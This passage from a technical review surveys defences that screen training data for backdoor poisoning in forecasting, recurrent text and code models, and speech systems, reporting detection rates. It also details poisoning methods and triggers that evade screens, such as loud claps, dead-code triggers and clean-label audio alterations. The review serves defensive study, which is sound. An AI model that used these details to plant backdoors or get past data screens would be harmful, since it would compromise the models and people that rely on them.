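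Two other methods avoid representations. *Sever* (2018) applies the spectral signatures calculation to gradients, which list how each adjustable number in the model would have to change to fit a sample better. This needs a loss but no classes, though each gradient has as many entries as the model has adjustable numbers. Nguyen and colleagues compare the rescaled readings directly, because forecasting models differ too much internally for one rule to suit them all. One hour of readings from a sensor can be compared with another moment by moment, whereas raw data is a poor basis for comparing photographs.

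If planted poison overlaps with clean data under several different scores, the defender should change the representation before trying yet another score.

### What replaces the class label

Class labels give a screen groups within which to compare samples, and they also concentrate poison aimed at one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so poison that makes up 1% of the pool makes up about 10% of the class it targets. Without classes, the share stays at 1%, and the guarantee for spectral signatures then requires poisoned and clean samples to be about three times as far apart.

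The simplest substitute is to cluster the representations and treat each cluster as a class. Nguyen and colleagues did this to run spectral signatures on forecasts, using k-means with 5, 10 or 20 clusters and keeping the best result. A defender who does not know where the poison is could not choose the number of clusters that way. Clusters can also fail in two ways. If they reflect the time of day, the poison may spread across all of them and remain rare in each. If the poison forms a cluster of its own, subtracting that cluster's average removes the shift the screen detects. In the two-dimensional example, this is the case ε = 1, where ε(1 − ε)Δ² is zero.

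Another option is to group examples by their outputs, for instance by dividing traffic forecasts into bands. This works if the attacker always wants the same output, but not if the attacker modifies the correct one, as in an attack by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi that put the word "new" before a function's correct name. They scored the whole pool as one group, which avoids arbitrary boundaries but loses the higher concentration of poisoned examples that classes provide.

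Comparing each item with its nearest neighbours needs no groups. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, did this for CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with captions. They compute one of their scores by dividing the distance from an item to its k-th nearest neighbour by each of its k neighbours' distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, then averaging the results. A score of 2 means the item's surroundings are about twice as sparse as its neighbours'. The same approach could work when the output is a graph or a long text, provided there is a sensible way to measure distance.

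Loss-based screens can use a forecasting error instead of the classification loss, but their thresholds can't be interpreted the same way. ABL's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a particular probability under the classification loss, but not under squared error. Squared error also depends on the units, so recording the same traffic in units ten times smaller makes it a hundred times larger.

A warning sign for any artificial grouping is that the flagged items change completely when the defender changes the number of groups.

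### The score

Anyone using a score to screen data must decide whether high or low values are suspicious. Huang and colleagues found poisoned image-caption pairs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found poisoned readings in unusually tight ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a forecasting backdoor works best when the poisoned inputs closely resemble each other. Applying the first rule to traffic data would therefore keep the poison and discard unusual but genuine traffic. Planting known poison in the data can show which values to flag, although a real attacker's trigger may behave differently. Flagging both extremes is safer but discards more clean data.

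Scores from different groups may also not be comparable. When Dey and Islam ranked SPECTRE's scores across all classes and removed the top 2,728 images, 2,372 of them came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison. The detection rate was 23%, and removing the same number of images from that class alone would have raised it to about 80%.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) replaces each raw score with its rank within the class. This makes scores comparable across classes, but every class then has a top 10%, including the clean ones. For clustering, the method flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. It would still flag the clean classes that Chen and colleagues saw split 70 to 30.

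When an example has several parts, its score can be the highest score among them instead of the average, which limits how much clean parts dilute the score of a poisoned one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi score a function by its most suspicious context vector. They also combine ten directions of variance instead of using one, because a block of added code can change the representation in several ways.

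A screen with a better detection score does not always produce a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam compared two methods that each removed the same number of images. Confident Learning, which uses a classifier's predictions to find wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.959. A test that compares each image with the average of each class had an AUROC of 0.951. After retraining, however, the attack still worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% of the time with the class averages. The two measures can disagree because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked images are removed.

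When an attacker chose label flips to evade the class-average test, the test caught 1.4% of them, while the cruder count of disagreeing neighbours caught 58.5%.

### What to do with flagged items

Removal is the simplest response, and the only one of the three that a data curator can use without knowing the right label. The screen determines how much clean data is lost, and the size of the pool determines how much that loss matters. To catch 90% of the poison in the truck-to-deer attack, the class-average test removed 69 clean images and SPECTRE removed 8,555. CIFAR-10 can spare more examples than ENZYMES, a collection of just 600 graphs that *MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024) uses to show how little data a graph classifier may have.

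Removing more poison can also stop lowering the attack success rate. Against an attacker who knew the screen, Dey and Islam caught 45% of the flips with one test and 28% with another. After retraining, the attack success rates were about 22% and 24% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish with three training runs.

Relabelling keeps the input and corrects its label. It suits dirty-label poison. For example, a correctly labelled stop sign with a sticker on it helps teach the model to ignore the sticker. The defender needs a reliable source for the new label, such as a human reviewer. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) suggests using label checks to prioritise items for human review, but warns that clean-label poison can evade them. Relabelling a clean-label sample would make things worse, because it would replace a correct label and leave the trigger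 in place.

Down-weighting reduces an item's influence on training. It preserves more data than removal but requires control of the training run, and a small weight may not be enough. Giving 500 poisoned samples a weight of 0.1 leaves them with very roughly the influence of 50, and the Narcissus attack needed only 25 poisoned samples. A weight of zero can also apply to just part of an example. Nguyen and colleagues drop the forecasting error for suspicious channels and keep training on the others, so if 30 of the city's sensors are bad, the model can still learn from the other 70.

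If clean accuracy falls sharply after retraining, the defender has probably discarded too much. If the backdoor survives although the screen caught nearly all the planted poison, the few samples it missed may be enough to implant the backdoor, or the examples may share data.

### When examples share data

In the traffic data, a new training example starts every five minutes and covers 24 readings from each sensor. One altered reading therefore enters 24 examples, and deleting one example leaves 23 copies of the reading. If the screen had an independent 90% chance of catching each copy, it would miss 2.4 copies on average and catch all 24 about 8% of the time. Overlapping examples tend to get similar scores, so a real screen may catch nearly all the copies or miss nearly all of them. Some copies will contain only part of the trigger and do less harm.

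Sharing readings between examples also raises the poisoning rate. An attacker who alters one reading in every 100, evenly spaced, puts an altered value into 24% of the examples. A screen that assumes at most 5% of examples are poisoned would therefore underestimate the rate, and deleting every affected example would remove almost a quarter of the city's data.

Graphs have the same problem, because a graph neural network mixes information from linked nodes. If every node has ten neighbours and their neighbourhoods do not overlap, two rounds of mixing spread one altered node's information to 100 others. Dropping one of those 100 from the training set leaves the altered node and its links in the graph.

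The remedy is to trace flagged examples back to the raw data they share, then mask or repair that data before rebuilding the examples. For each reading, the defender can count how many flagged examples contain it. If the screen flagged all 24 examples containing one altered reading and no others, that reading would score 24 out of 24, while a clean reading ten steps away would score 14.

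## Recurrent networks: where in the sequence to look

A recurrent network has one hidden state per step, so a defender who needs a single vector per sample has to pick one state or combine several. A poor choice can hide the poison, because a trigger may occupy only a few steps of a long sequence.

### How an early trigger fades

In the notation of Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, the simplest recurrent network computes

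h_t = σ(Ux_t + Wh_{t−1} + b),

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, σ is a fixed non-linear function, and U, W and b hold the network's adjustable numbers. An early input can influence h_t only through h_{t−1}, so it has to survive every update in between.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, makes this easier by keeping a second list of numbers, the cell state:

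c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t.

The forget gate f_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The input gate i_t sets how much of the new material g_t to add. The hidden state is a filtered copy of the cell state c_t. At each later step, the forget gate multiplies whatever a trigger added to the cell state, so the trigger's contribution shrinks. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the contribution remains after 100 steps and 13% after 200. A constant gate of 0.95 leaves 0.6% after 100 steps.

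A network can learn to hold the gate close to 1 for information it needs, including information about a backdoor trigger. If a classifier reads only the final state, a trigger must alter that state to change the answer. But an alteration large enough to change the answer may still be too small for a screen to find, because the ordinary content of the texts may cause more variation. In models with attention, the output can also draw directly on earlier hidden states, so a backdoor can work while leaving almost no trace in the final state.

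Many LSTMs are bidirectional, meaning that a second network reads the sequence backwards and the model joins the two final states. Information from the middle of the sequence is then the hardest to preserve in either final state. Maini and colleagues padded film reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences until these made up two-thirds of each text. After training on 10,000 examples, a bidirectional LSTM classified 86% of reviews correctly when the review came last, but only 50%, the same as guessing, when it was in the middle. Versions that combined all the hidden states classified 84% to 87% correctly when the review was in the middle. The problem was milder in texts of under 100 words. These experiments used clean data, but a trigger in the middle of a long text would probably be hard for such a network to learn and hard to detect from its final states.

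### Averages and attention

A defence can average all the hidden states instead of using the final one, but this dilutes a short trigger. A five-word trigger in a 231-word review supplies about 2% of the states, although later states may carry some of its effect. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) uses such an average on transformers, which are networks built around attention instead of recurrence. It limits the dilution in long files by cutting them into chunks and keeping the highest chunk score.

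Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, called a context vector:

z = Σ α_t h_t, with α_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ_j exp(h_j · q).

The query q is a vector that determines which hidden states get the most weight. If h · q is 0 for 230 states and 8 for the trigger's state, the trigger's state gets 93% of the weight, compared with 0.4% in a plain average. This weighting helps only if the network has learned to attend to the trigger. A model that writes its answer word by word computes a new query and a new context vector for each word, so each sample has several context vectors to score.

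### Poisoned functions and their names

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared these vectors in 2020, using models that predict a function's name from its code. They trained the models on about 490,000 Java functions and 408,000 Python functions. One model was a bidirectional LSTM with attention that read up to 128 tokens of each function. The other, code2seq, breaks a program's syntax tree into many paths and encodes each path separately. It averages the encodings to produce the encoder's output, and its attention works on the separate paths.

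They poisoned the data in four ways, by combining two kinds of trigger with two kinds of target. The trigger was code that never runs, either the same line every time, `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, or an "if" or "while" statement generated at random from a small grammar. The target was either the fixed name "create entry" or the function's correct name with "new" in front.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the LSTM already gave the fixed name to at least 97% of triggered functions. Adding "new" was harder to learn, and at a 10% rate the model did so for about 70% of triggered Java functions and 18% of triggered Python functions.

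The table shows detection rates for different vectors from the LSTM on Java. The screen removed 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned, and the last row gives the detection rate expected from removing the same number at random.

| Vector | Fixed name, fixed trigger (5% poison) | Fixed name, random trigger (5%) | "New" added, fixed trigger (10%) | "New" added, random trigger (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
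| Encoder's final states | 100% | 99.99% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Context vectors, scored separately | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| Average of the context vectors | 100% | 99.99% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Decoder states, scored separately | 100% | 99.99% | 24.0% | 53.0% |
| Average of the input tokens' vectors | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Random removal | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 15% |

Averaging the context vectors did no harm when the attacker wanted a fixed name, but it was worse than random removal when the attacker wanted "new" added before the correct name. This is probably because the trigger determines every word of a fixed name but only the first word of the modified one. The other context vectors relate to ordinary code, so averaging dilutes the one that carries the trigger. The last method in the table, which uses the tokens' vectors before the LSTM has processed them, failed in every case.

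The LSTM's final states exposed at least 97% of the poison in 14 of 16 settings across both languages and all the poisoning rates. In each of those 14, retraining on the remaining data cut the attack success rate to 0.4% or less. The context vectors did much worse at a 1% poisoning rate, where they exposed none of the poison in Java. In one Python test they exposed 57% of it, and the backdoor still worked 98.7% of the time after retraining.

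Neither vector was always better. With 5% poison in the Java data and "new" as the target, the final states caught 48% of the samples with the fixed trigger, and the context vectors caught 99.8%. With the random trigger, the final states caught 98.6% and the context vectors 6.7%. A defender who does not know the trigger has good reason to try both, though this loses more clean data.

These good results for the final state come from a favourable case. The fixed trigger sat at the beginning of the function, where the backward half of a bidirectional LSTM finishes reading, and the functions were at most 128 tokens long, which is short compared with an hour of audio.

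In code2seq, searching the encoder's output never found more than 32% of the poisoned examples, presumably because the dead code affects only some of the paths averaged to produce that output. Searching the context vectors found at least 93% in Java at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. In one test, however, the backdoor still worked 32% of the time after retraining, even though this search had found 96% of the poisoned examples. In Python, finding 84% was enough to reduce another backdoor's success rate to 0.04%.

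### Why one direction was not enough

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi often found little poison with standard spectral signatures, especially at low poisoning rates, so they scored each sample along several directions instead of one:

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̄)Vᵀ‖.

R(x) is the sample's representation, R̄ is the average representation, and the rows of V are the top k singular vectors. The score is the length of the sample's deviation from the average after projection onto those k directions. With k = 1, it ranks samples exactly as the original method does. Inserted code can shift a representation in several directions at once. In a mixed pool without classes, the largest differences may be between kinds of program, so the poison's direction could also rank below the first.

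Using more directions also adds noise. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction, and the poison is shifted by 5 along one of them. If the screen includes that direction, the shift adds 25 to the squared score on average; otherwise it adds nothing. With k = 1, 25 is about 18 standard deviations of the clean squared scores, but the screen may miss the right direction. With k = 10, the screen is more likely to include it, and 25 is still 5.6 standard deviations. With k = 100, 25 is only 1.8 standard deviations.

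Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose k = 10 after comparing values from 1 to 10. Detection often improved sharply beyond k = 1, but it did not rise steadily with k. They could make this comparison because they knew which samples were poisoned, so a defender would have to add known poisoned samples to choose k the same way.

### Looking for the trigger word

Another approach is to ask which word moved the hidden state. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, give each word two scores and add them up:

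f(w_i) = ‖h_i − h_{i−1}‖∞ + ‖h_last − h′_last‖∞.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute entry in a vector. The first term measures how much the hidden state changes when the network reads word i, so it can detect a trigger whose effect later fades. The second measures how much the final state changes if the defender deletes the word and reruns the text. These reruns add one run per word, or nearly 6 million runs for 25,000 film reviews averaging 231 words.

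The screen keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. Rare words can also get high scores, so it then looks for a keyword that scores highly in many texts with the same label. For each pair of keyword and label, it computes

g = (average f) × log₁₀(m) × log₁₀(s/m), with s = (0.1n)²,

where n is the number of texts in the pool and m is the number of texts with that label that have the word as a keyword. The two logarithms reduce the ranking of words that are very rare or very common. For 25,000 reviews, their product is zero at m = 1, 4.3 at m = 5 and 11.1 at m = 500, and it peaks at 11.5 when m = 2,500. The screen takes the word with the highest g and removes every text that has it as a keyword.

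Chen and Dai tested this on a bidirectional LSTM with collections of film reviews, encyclopaedia entries, newsgroup posts and news reports. They poisoned each collection with six trigger sentences, one at a time, such as "time flies like an arrow", at rates of 2% to 4%. Across the 24 poisoned collections, the screen found 92% to 100% of the poison, and at least 90% of what it removed was poisoned. The defender needed no trusted data and did not have to know the poisoning rate or the target class.

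After retraining, the attack success rate on film reviews was still 10% to 15%. Most of that is probably ordinary error, since the retrained models also misclassified about 13% of normal reviews. On the other collections, the attack success rate was below 5%, with one exception at 12%.

The screen always picks a word, even if nobody has poisoned the data. On clean pools it removed between 0.9% and 6.9% of the texts, and accuracy on the newsgroup posts fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. Scoring pairs of adjacent words reduced these losses but lowered the minimum detection rate to 83%.

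Keyword identification assumes that there is one backdoor and that its poisoned texts share an influential word. An attacker can break the second assumption by paraphrasing the trigger or using a writing style as the trigger. The method should also be hard to apply to sensor readings, which rarely repeat exactly, unless the defender first groups similar readings.

### Is it the network or the data?

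Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's LSTM results are the clearest evidence that the data matters. With the same random trigger, a fixed target name and a 1% poisoning rate, using the final states detected 3.9% of the poisoned examples in Java and 99.8% in Python. They give one figure per setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap. Comparing the LSTM with code2seq gives better evidence about architecture, since both learned from the same Java functions, but the two models also receive the code in different forms.

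Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, got much worse results with another LSTM. They poisoned Pythia, which suggests the next piece of code to a programmer, so that it would recommend insecure settings. The trigger was ordinary code that calls for such a setting, with nothing foreign inserted. They gave the defender some of the attacker's samples to help detect the poison. Spectral signatures, applied to the last hidden state, found at least 98% of the poison that promoted an obsolete internet security protocol, but also flagged 18% to 21% of clean samples. For poison that promoted a weak encryption mode, they found about 40% and flagged at least half the clean samples. Activation clustering found nearly all of both kinds of poison, but flagged 34% to 88% of clean samples.

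The encryption attack barely worked on Pythia, which may be why it left so little trace. But a weak backdoor can also be easy to find. The Python attack that added "new" worked only 18% of the time, yet the LSTM's final states exposed nearly all of its poison. Schuster and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a transformer, and both screens had high false positive rates on it too. This comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because Pythia reads syntax trees and GPT-2 reads plain text.

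Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023) come nearest to a controlled comparison in *BadCS*. They used the same data and triggers to attack four code-search models: a bidirectional LSTM, a small transformer trained from scratch, and two transformers pretrained on large amounts of code. Spectral signatures did little better than random removal on any of them. The method found 7% to 23% of the poisoned samples with the LSTM and 11% to 24% with the small transformer, while flagging about 13% of clean samples.

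Results for keyword identification differed more sharply between models. When the trigger was an inserted block of code, the method found 29% to 60% of the poison in the LSTM, 80% to 100% in the small transformer, and none in the two pretrained models. A screen designed for LSTMs therefore worked better on the small transformer, and pretraining seems to have mattered more than recurrence. The evidence is weak because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 poisoned Python samples and 10 Java ones. The attacker also controlled the training, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

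Activation clustering scored perfectly on film reviews in a 2018 test by Chen and colleagues, but that result does not show where in the sequence to look in a recurrent network. Their network was convolutional, so it scanned short runs of words without carrying a hidden state forward, and the trigger always came at the end of the review. Few screening tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to use recurrent networks. Newer work such as *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), which found activation clustering weak even at a 20% poisoning rate, uses transformers. Telltale, a screen meant for any type of data, has been tested on an LSTM.

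Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, a survey of attacks on language models, complains that researchers often compare LSTMs with transformers without tuning both properly. None of the experiments above varies only the trigger's position in the sequence, so they cannot show how much position affects detection. A defender can test this by planting the same trigger at the start, middle or end of sequences in separate copies of the pool, training a network on each copy, and comparing the detection rates for the final state and the context vectors. If the backdoor works when the trigger is in the middle but the final state does not expose it, the defender should score the context vectors or individual words instead.

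## Speech and audio

Digital audio is a waveform, a list of sound-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second in speech collections. Most speech models first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, turned spoken commands into grids of 124 moments by 129 frequencies. An image classifier can learn from such a grid as if it were a photograph, so most methods for screening image data for poison will run on speech with little new code, though whether they find the poison depends largely on the trigger.

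### Kinds of audio trigger

An attacker usually adds a trigger sound while leaving the speech audible, whereas a patch on a photograph replaces the pixels beneath it. The sound can start at any moment, and someone who plays it near another person's microphone cannot time it precisely. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor worked much less well when the trigger came at a moment not used in the training data, so they spread the trigger over all possible positions in the poisoned recordings. Screening for poisoned recordings therefore cannot rely on their sharing an unusual patch in the same part of the spectrogram.

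Their trigger was also quieter than ordinary background noise, and nobody would have noticed it by listening to the recordings. With about 2% of the training data poisoned, it worked at least 98% of the time when they added it digitally.

Other triggers change the whole recording. Attackers have used a raised pitch, an altered rhythm, an emotional tone of voice and the echo of a particular room. Signal dilution is less of a problem here because the trigger is present throughout the recording. But these triggers resemble innocent variation, since speakers have different voices and record in different rooms with different microphones. For recordings of a single word, the two groups that activation clustering finds could easily be high and low voices, or phone and studio recordings.

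### Filtering with clusters that ignore labels

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues first presented their pool screen for spoken commands at a workshop in 2023 and describe it in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026). It relies on DINO ("distillation with no labels"), a way of training a network to represent recordings without labels for their content. DINO uses two networks, a student and a teacher. Each receives its own copy of a recording, with different noise and echo added, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

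The screen has six steps:

1. Train DINO on the whole suspect pool, ignoring the labels.
2. Compute a representation of every recording.
3. Use k-means to divide the representations into 1,000 clusters.
4. Find the most common label in each cluster and discard every recording with a different label.
5. Apply linear discriminant analysis to the remaining recordings. This finds the directions that best separate the labelled classes. Project the whole original pool, including the discarded recordings, onto those directions.
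6. Cluster the projected pool into 1,000 groups, filter it by majority label again, and train the final model on what remains.

Thebaud and colleagues tested this on Google's Speech Commands, which has 85,511 one-second training recordings in 12 classes. Ten classes are command words such as "left" and "stop", one is silence and background noise, and one contains all other words. They added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in the "other words" class and relabelled them "left". Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time. The screen removed 99.72% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data, after which the attack succeeded 0.25% of the time, the same as after removing all the poison by hand. Without its last two steps, the screen removed 7.4% of the clean data and the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time.

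The screen works because DINO never learns the false labels. In Dey and Islam's tests, learning false labels moved mislabelled images in among the wrong class. DINO places a recording of "bed" with a clap, falsely labelled "left", near other recordings of "bed". Those are labelled "other words", so the "left" label stands out. The noise added during DINO's training probably helps too, because it trains the network to represent a recording in much the same way with or without a quiet background sound.

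Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned data but also 43% of the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned data and 24% of the clean data, much worse than removing recordings at random. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that screening methods designed for images may work poorly because the trigger is overlaid on the speech instead of replacing it.

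Another possible explanation is the high proportion of poisoned recordings in the "left" class. The attacker poisoned about 6% of the pool, or 5,407 recordings, but the "left" class had only 3,577 clean ones, so about 60% of the recordings labelled "left" were poisoned. A screen that treats the smaller of two groups as suspicious would discard the clean recordings in that class. The test shows that the two image screens fail when most of a class is poisoned, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on speech with less poison.

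The results of the DINO filter varied with the trigger:

| Trigger | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap at 10% volume, at the start | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |
| Clap at 10% volume, at a random moment | 99.85% | 5.72% | 0.25% |
| Clap at 2% volume | 99.82% | 5.83% | 0.49% |
| Clap at 50% volume | 0.02% | 5.83% | 99.51% |
| Whistle | 99.82% | 5.72% | 1.23% |
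| Music throughout | 98.61% | 5.71% | 20.83% |
| Dog's bark | 97.56% | 7.98% | 22.06% |
| No poison | None present | 5.45% | No attack |

The loud clap probably defeats the filter by dominating the representation. Recordings with the clap then form their own clusters, in which nearly every label is "left", so the majority vote keeps them. Signal dilution weakens most screens but helps this one, because the false label is easier to detect when the trigger has less effect on the representation. With the bark, the filter missed about 130 poisoned recordings, enough for the attack to work about a fifth of the time.

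A defender who assumes that the attacker chose only one target class can limit removal to the class with the most suspicious recordings. In the main test, this cut the loss of clean data to 0.26%. The method failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the recordings of "no", only about 313 samples, because the filter picked the wrong class and left all the poisoned samples in the pool. The attack success rate in that test was 97.5%.

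Thebaud and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters after trying between 12 and 10,000 and measuring how much poison each number removed. A defender could make this comparison only by planting poison. With too few clusters, some would mix many words. Because "other words" makes up 63% of the pool, a mixed cluster would usually take that label, and the filter would then discard the command words in it.

### Poison with correct labels

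The DINO filter flags recordings whose labels don't match their sound, so it should miss most clean-label poison. If the trigger is quiet, a poisoned recording stays grouped with other recordings of the same word, which have the same label. If the trigger is loud, the poisoned recordings may form their own cluster, but they pass the vote because they all have the same correct label. Thebaud and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks.

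The filter might still work if an attack alters a recording enough to move it into another word's cluster. Clean-label attacks often alter a sample's content as well as adding a trigger. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) ran such an attack on spoken language understanding, in which a model turns a command into a short sequence of values for the action, object and location. They used Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of about 30,000 short recordings. The attacker wanted the model to interpret "activate" as "deactivate" when a recording contained a car horn.

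They first trained a stand-in model on clean data. They then slightly altered some recordings labelled "deactivate" until the stand-in classified them as "activate", added the horn, and kept the original labels. A model trained on these recordings has difficulty predicting the label from the speech, so it learns to use the horn.

Their poisoning rates are shares of the eligible recordings, here those already labelled "deactivate", so the share of the whole pool is lower. When they chose recordings at random, the attack succeeded 21% of the time at a 5% rate and 97% at a 10% rate. Choosing recordings that were already hard for the stand-in to classify raised these success rates to 79.5% and 99.8%. At a 1.5% rate, success averaged 71.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points, so the one run that reached 99.3% was lucky. At 10%, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation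 4.4 points.

All six researchers had worked on the DINO filter, but here they tried two other defences. One was a classifier trained to recognise recordings altered to fool a model. Before training, they removed whatever it flagged. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the attack success rate fell to about 1%, and at 20% it fell from 99.7% to 23.7%. This is surprising because the classifier was not very good at telling poisoned recordings from clean ones, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at these rates. Clean-label attacks at low poisoning rates are unstable, so removing part of the poison may have been enough to stop them.

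The other defence tried to clean the recordings instead of removing them. It cut the attack success rate to 4.7% at a 5% poisoning rate, but only to 82.1% at 10%. Over ten further runs at 10%, the attack success rate averaged 46.9%. Li Xinyuan and colleagues think the cleaning removed the subtle alteration and left the horn in the recording. Both defences look for the alteration, so neither is likely to help against a clean-label attack that adds only a trigger. The attacker in these tests did not know about either defence.

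Li Xinyuan and colleagues did not test whether the altered recordings would change cluster under DINO. Most of the recordings would probably stay in their original clusters, because the alterations were quiet and the attacker computed them to fool a different kind of network. The hard-to-classify recordings might be an exception, since some may have sounded like "activate" before they were altered.

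### Disturbing a recording

Two recordings can be blended as easily as two photographs, so STRIP needs little adaptation for sound. The main problem is volume, because a loud recording can drown out a quiet one. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, solve this by adjusting the volume of the second recording, p, before adding it to the first, x. The blend is x + αp, with

α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) Σp²)),

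where q is the chosen difference in loudness in decibels. At q = 0 the two recordings have equal energy, and at q = 10 the second has a tenth of the energy of the first.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, tested STRIP's assumption that a trigger survives blending and the opposite assumption that a disturbance breaks the trigger. Their method checks inputs at run time rather than screening a data pool, but the results show which disturbances expose which triggers.

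STEP disturbs each recording in two ways. It blends in other speech, which should change the predicted label unless a trigger controls that label. It also applies changes that leave the speech intelligible, such as adding noise or echo, altering the speed or removing high frequencies. These should not change the predicted label of a clean recording, but they may break a fragile trigger. For each kind of disturbance, STEP records how often the predicted label changes and compares the pattern with those of trusted clean recordings. It then combines the two resulting scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings.

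Wang and colleagues tried seven attacks on a model that identifies 251 speakers, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They compared STEP with STRIP and three other checks designed for images. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, where 50% equals guessing.

| Trigger | STRIP | NEO | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97 | 48.91 | 50.05 | 8.82 | 99.97 |
| Everyday background sound | 100.00 | 50.14 | 50.00 | 10.34 | 99.85 |
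| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97 | 47.27 | 49.99 | 85.36 | 100.00 |
| Raised pitch with a masked tone | 91.61 | 49.82 | 50.00 | 16.40 | 97.34 |
| Stylistic sound effect | 88.42 | 50.17 | 50.00 | 21.04 | 94.96 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 76.56 | 50.16 | 50.01 | 13.02 | 97.65 |
| Room echo | 76.23 | 50.44 | 50.01 | 4.77 | 95.67 |
| Average | 90.39 | 49.56 | 50.01 | 22.82 | 97.92 |

SCALE-UP amplifies an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For audio, this means raising the volume, but many speech models first adjust every recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change and makes the check useless. On a speech system without this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 98%.

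NEO looks for a trigger in one place by masking a tenth of a second at a time. Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to triggers that cover the whole recording, but that doesn't explain why it also failed on the background sound, which they describe as localised. TeCo checks how predictions hold up under different kinds of corruption. Its scores were mostly far below 50%, so it usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues think the corruptions damaged the clean speech more than they damaged the triggers.

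Neither of STEP's disturbances was enough by itself. Blending alone scored 99.8% on the steady tone but 58% on room echo, while the intelligible changes alone scored 89.5% on the steady tone and 94% on room echo. An attacker could try to design a trigger that passes both tests, but Wang and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

A defender could adapt STEP to screen a training pool by training a network on the pool and then checking every recording in it. This would take 26 runs of the network per recording, or 2.6 million runs for a pool of 100,000, and would require some trusted clean speech. STEP might also work less well this way, because a network can memorise its training recordings and give stable answers to them whether or not they contain a trigger.

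### Voice authentication

*MASTERKEY* (2023) describes an attack on voice authentication systems, which decide whether speakers are who they claim to be. The attack builds its poison from the voices of many speakers, so the poisoned samples resemble an average voice. Activation clustering performs poorly against it because the poison does not stand out. *MASTERKEY* proposes averaging all the representations in the pool and removing samples too close to the average. This is the reverse of what spectral signatures do, and it would discard genuine speakers with ordinary voices if the threshold were too loose.

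Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) evaluated a pool screen in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*. The screen assesses whole user accounts, each containing ten three-second recordings. They poisoned 5% of accounts by raising the pitch of every recording and adding a high-pitched signal. In another 5%, they replaced half the recordings with recordings of an attacker's voice.

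The first stage of the screen scores each recording by its pitch, its high-frequency energy and how much both vary, then combines the scores for each account, all without a neural network. In a collection of 988 accounts, it flagged all of the roughly 49 accounts with triggers, along with 28 legitimate ones. It left another 59 for human review, most of them legitimate. The second stage is a classifier trained on labelled examples of both attacks. It found 93% to 95% of the accounts with replaced recordings.

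Mohammadi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from at least 95% to between 4% and 15%. But they seem to count an attack as successful whenever the second stage misses an account with a trigger, instead of testing a retrained authentication system. The screen's features also match the planted trigger, and the second stage is trained on examples of both attacks, so a trigger based on room echo could pass both stages.

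### Speech language models

A speech language model answers written questions about a recording, such as what someone said or how they felt. It typically has an audio encoder that turns sound into representations, a language model, and a small network that connects the two. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned such a model with a 0.22-second typewriter click. They changed the labels of 5% of the samples for transcription and 7.5% for emotion, gender or age. With their main encoder, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of the four tasks.

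Fortier and colleagues found that the representations of poisoned and clean recordings were not directly separable. They grouped first by traits that the model had learned to report, such as gender, and only secondarily by the backdoor. This suggests that a screen looking for two clusters would often separate men from women instead of poisoned recordings from clean ones. A defender might do better by dividing the recordings by these traits first, then looking for poison within each group. The researchers base their warning on how the representations are arranged, and it would be worth checking against the detection rates of actual screens.

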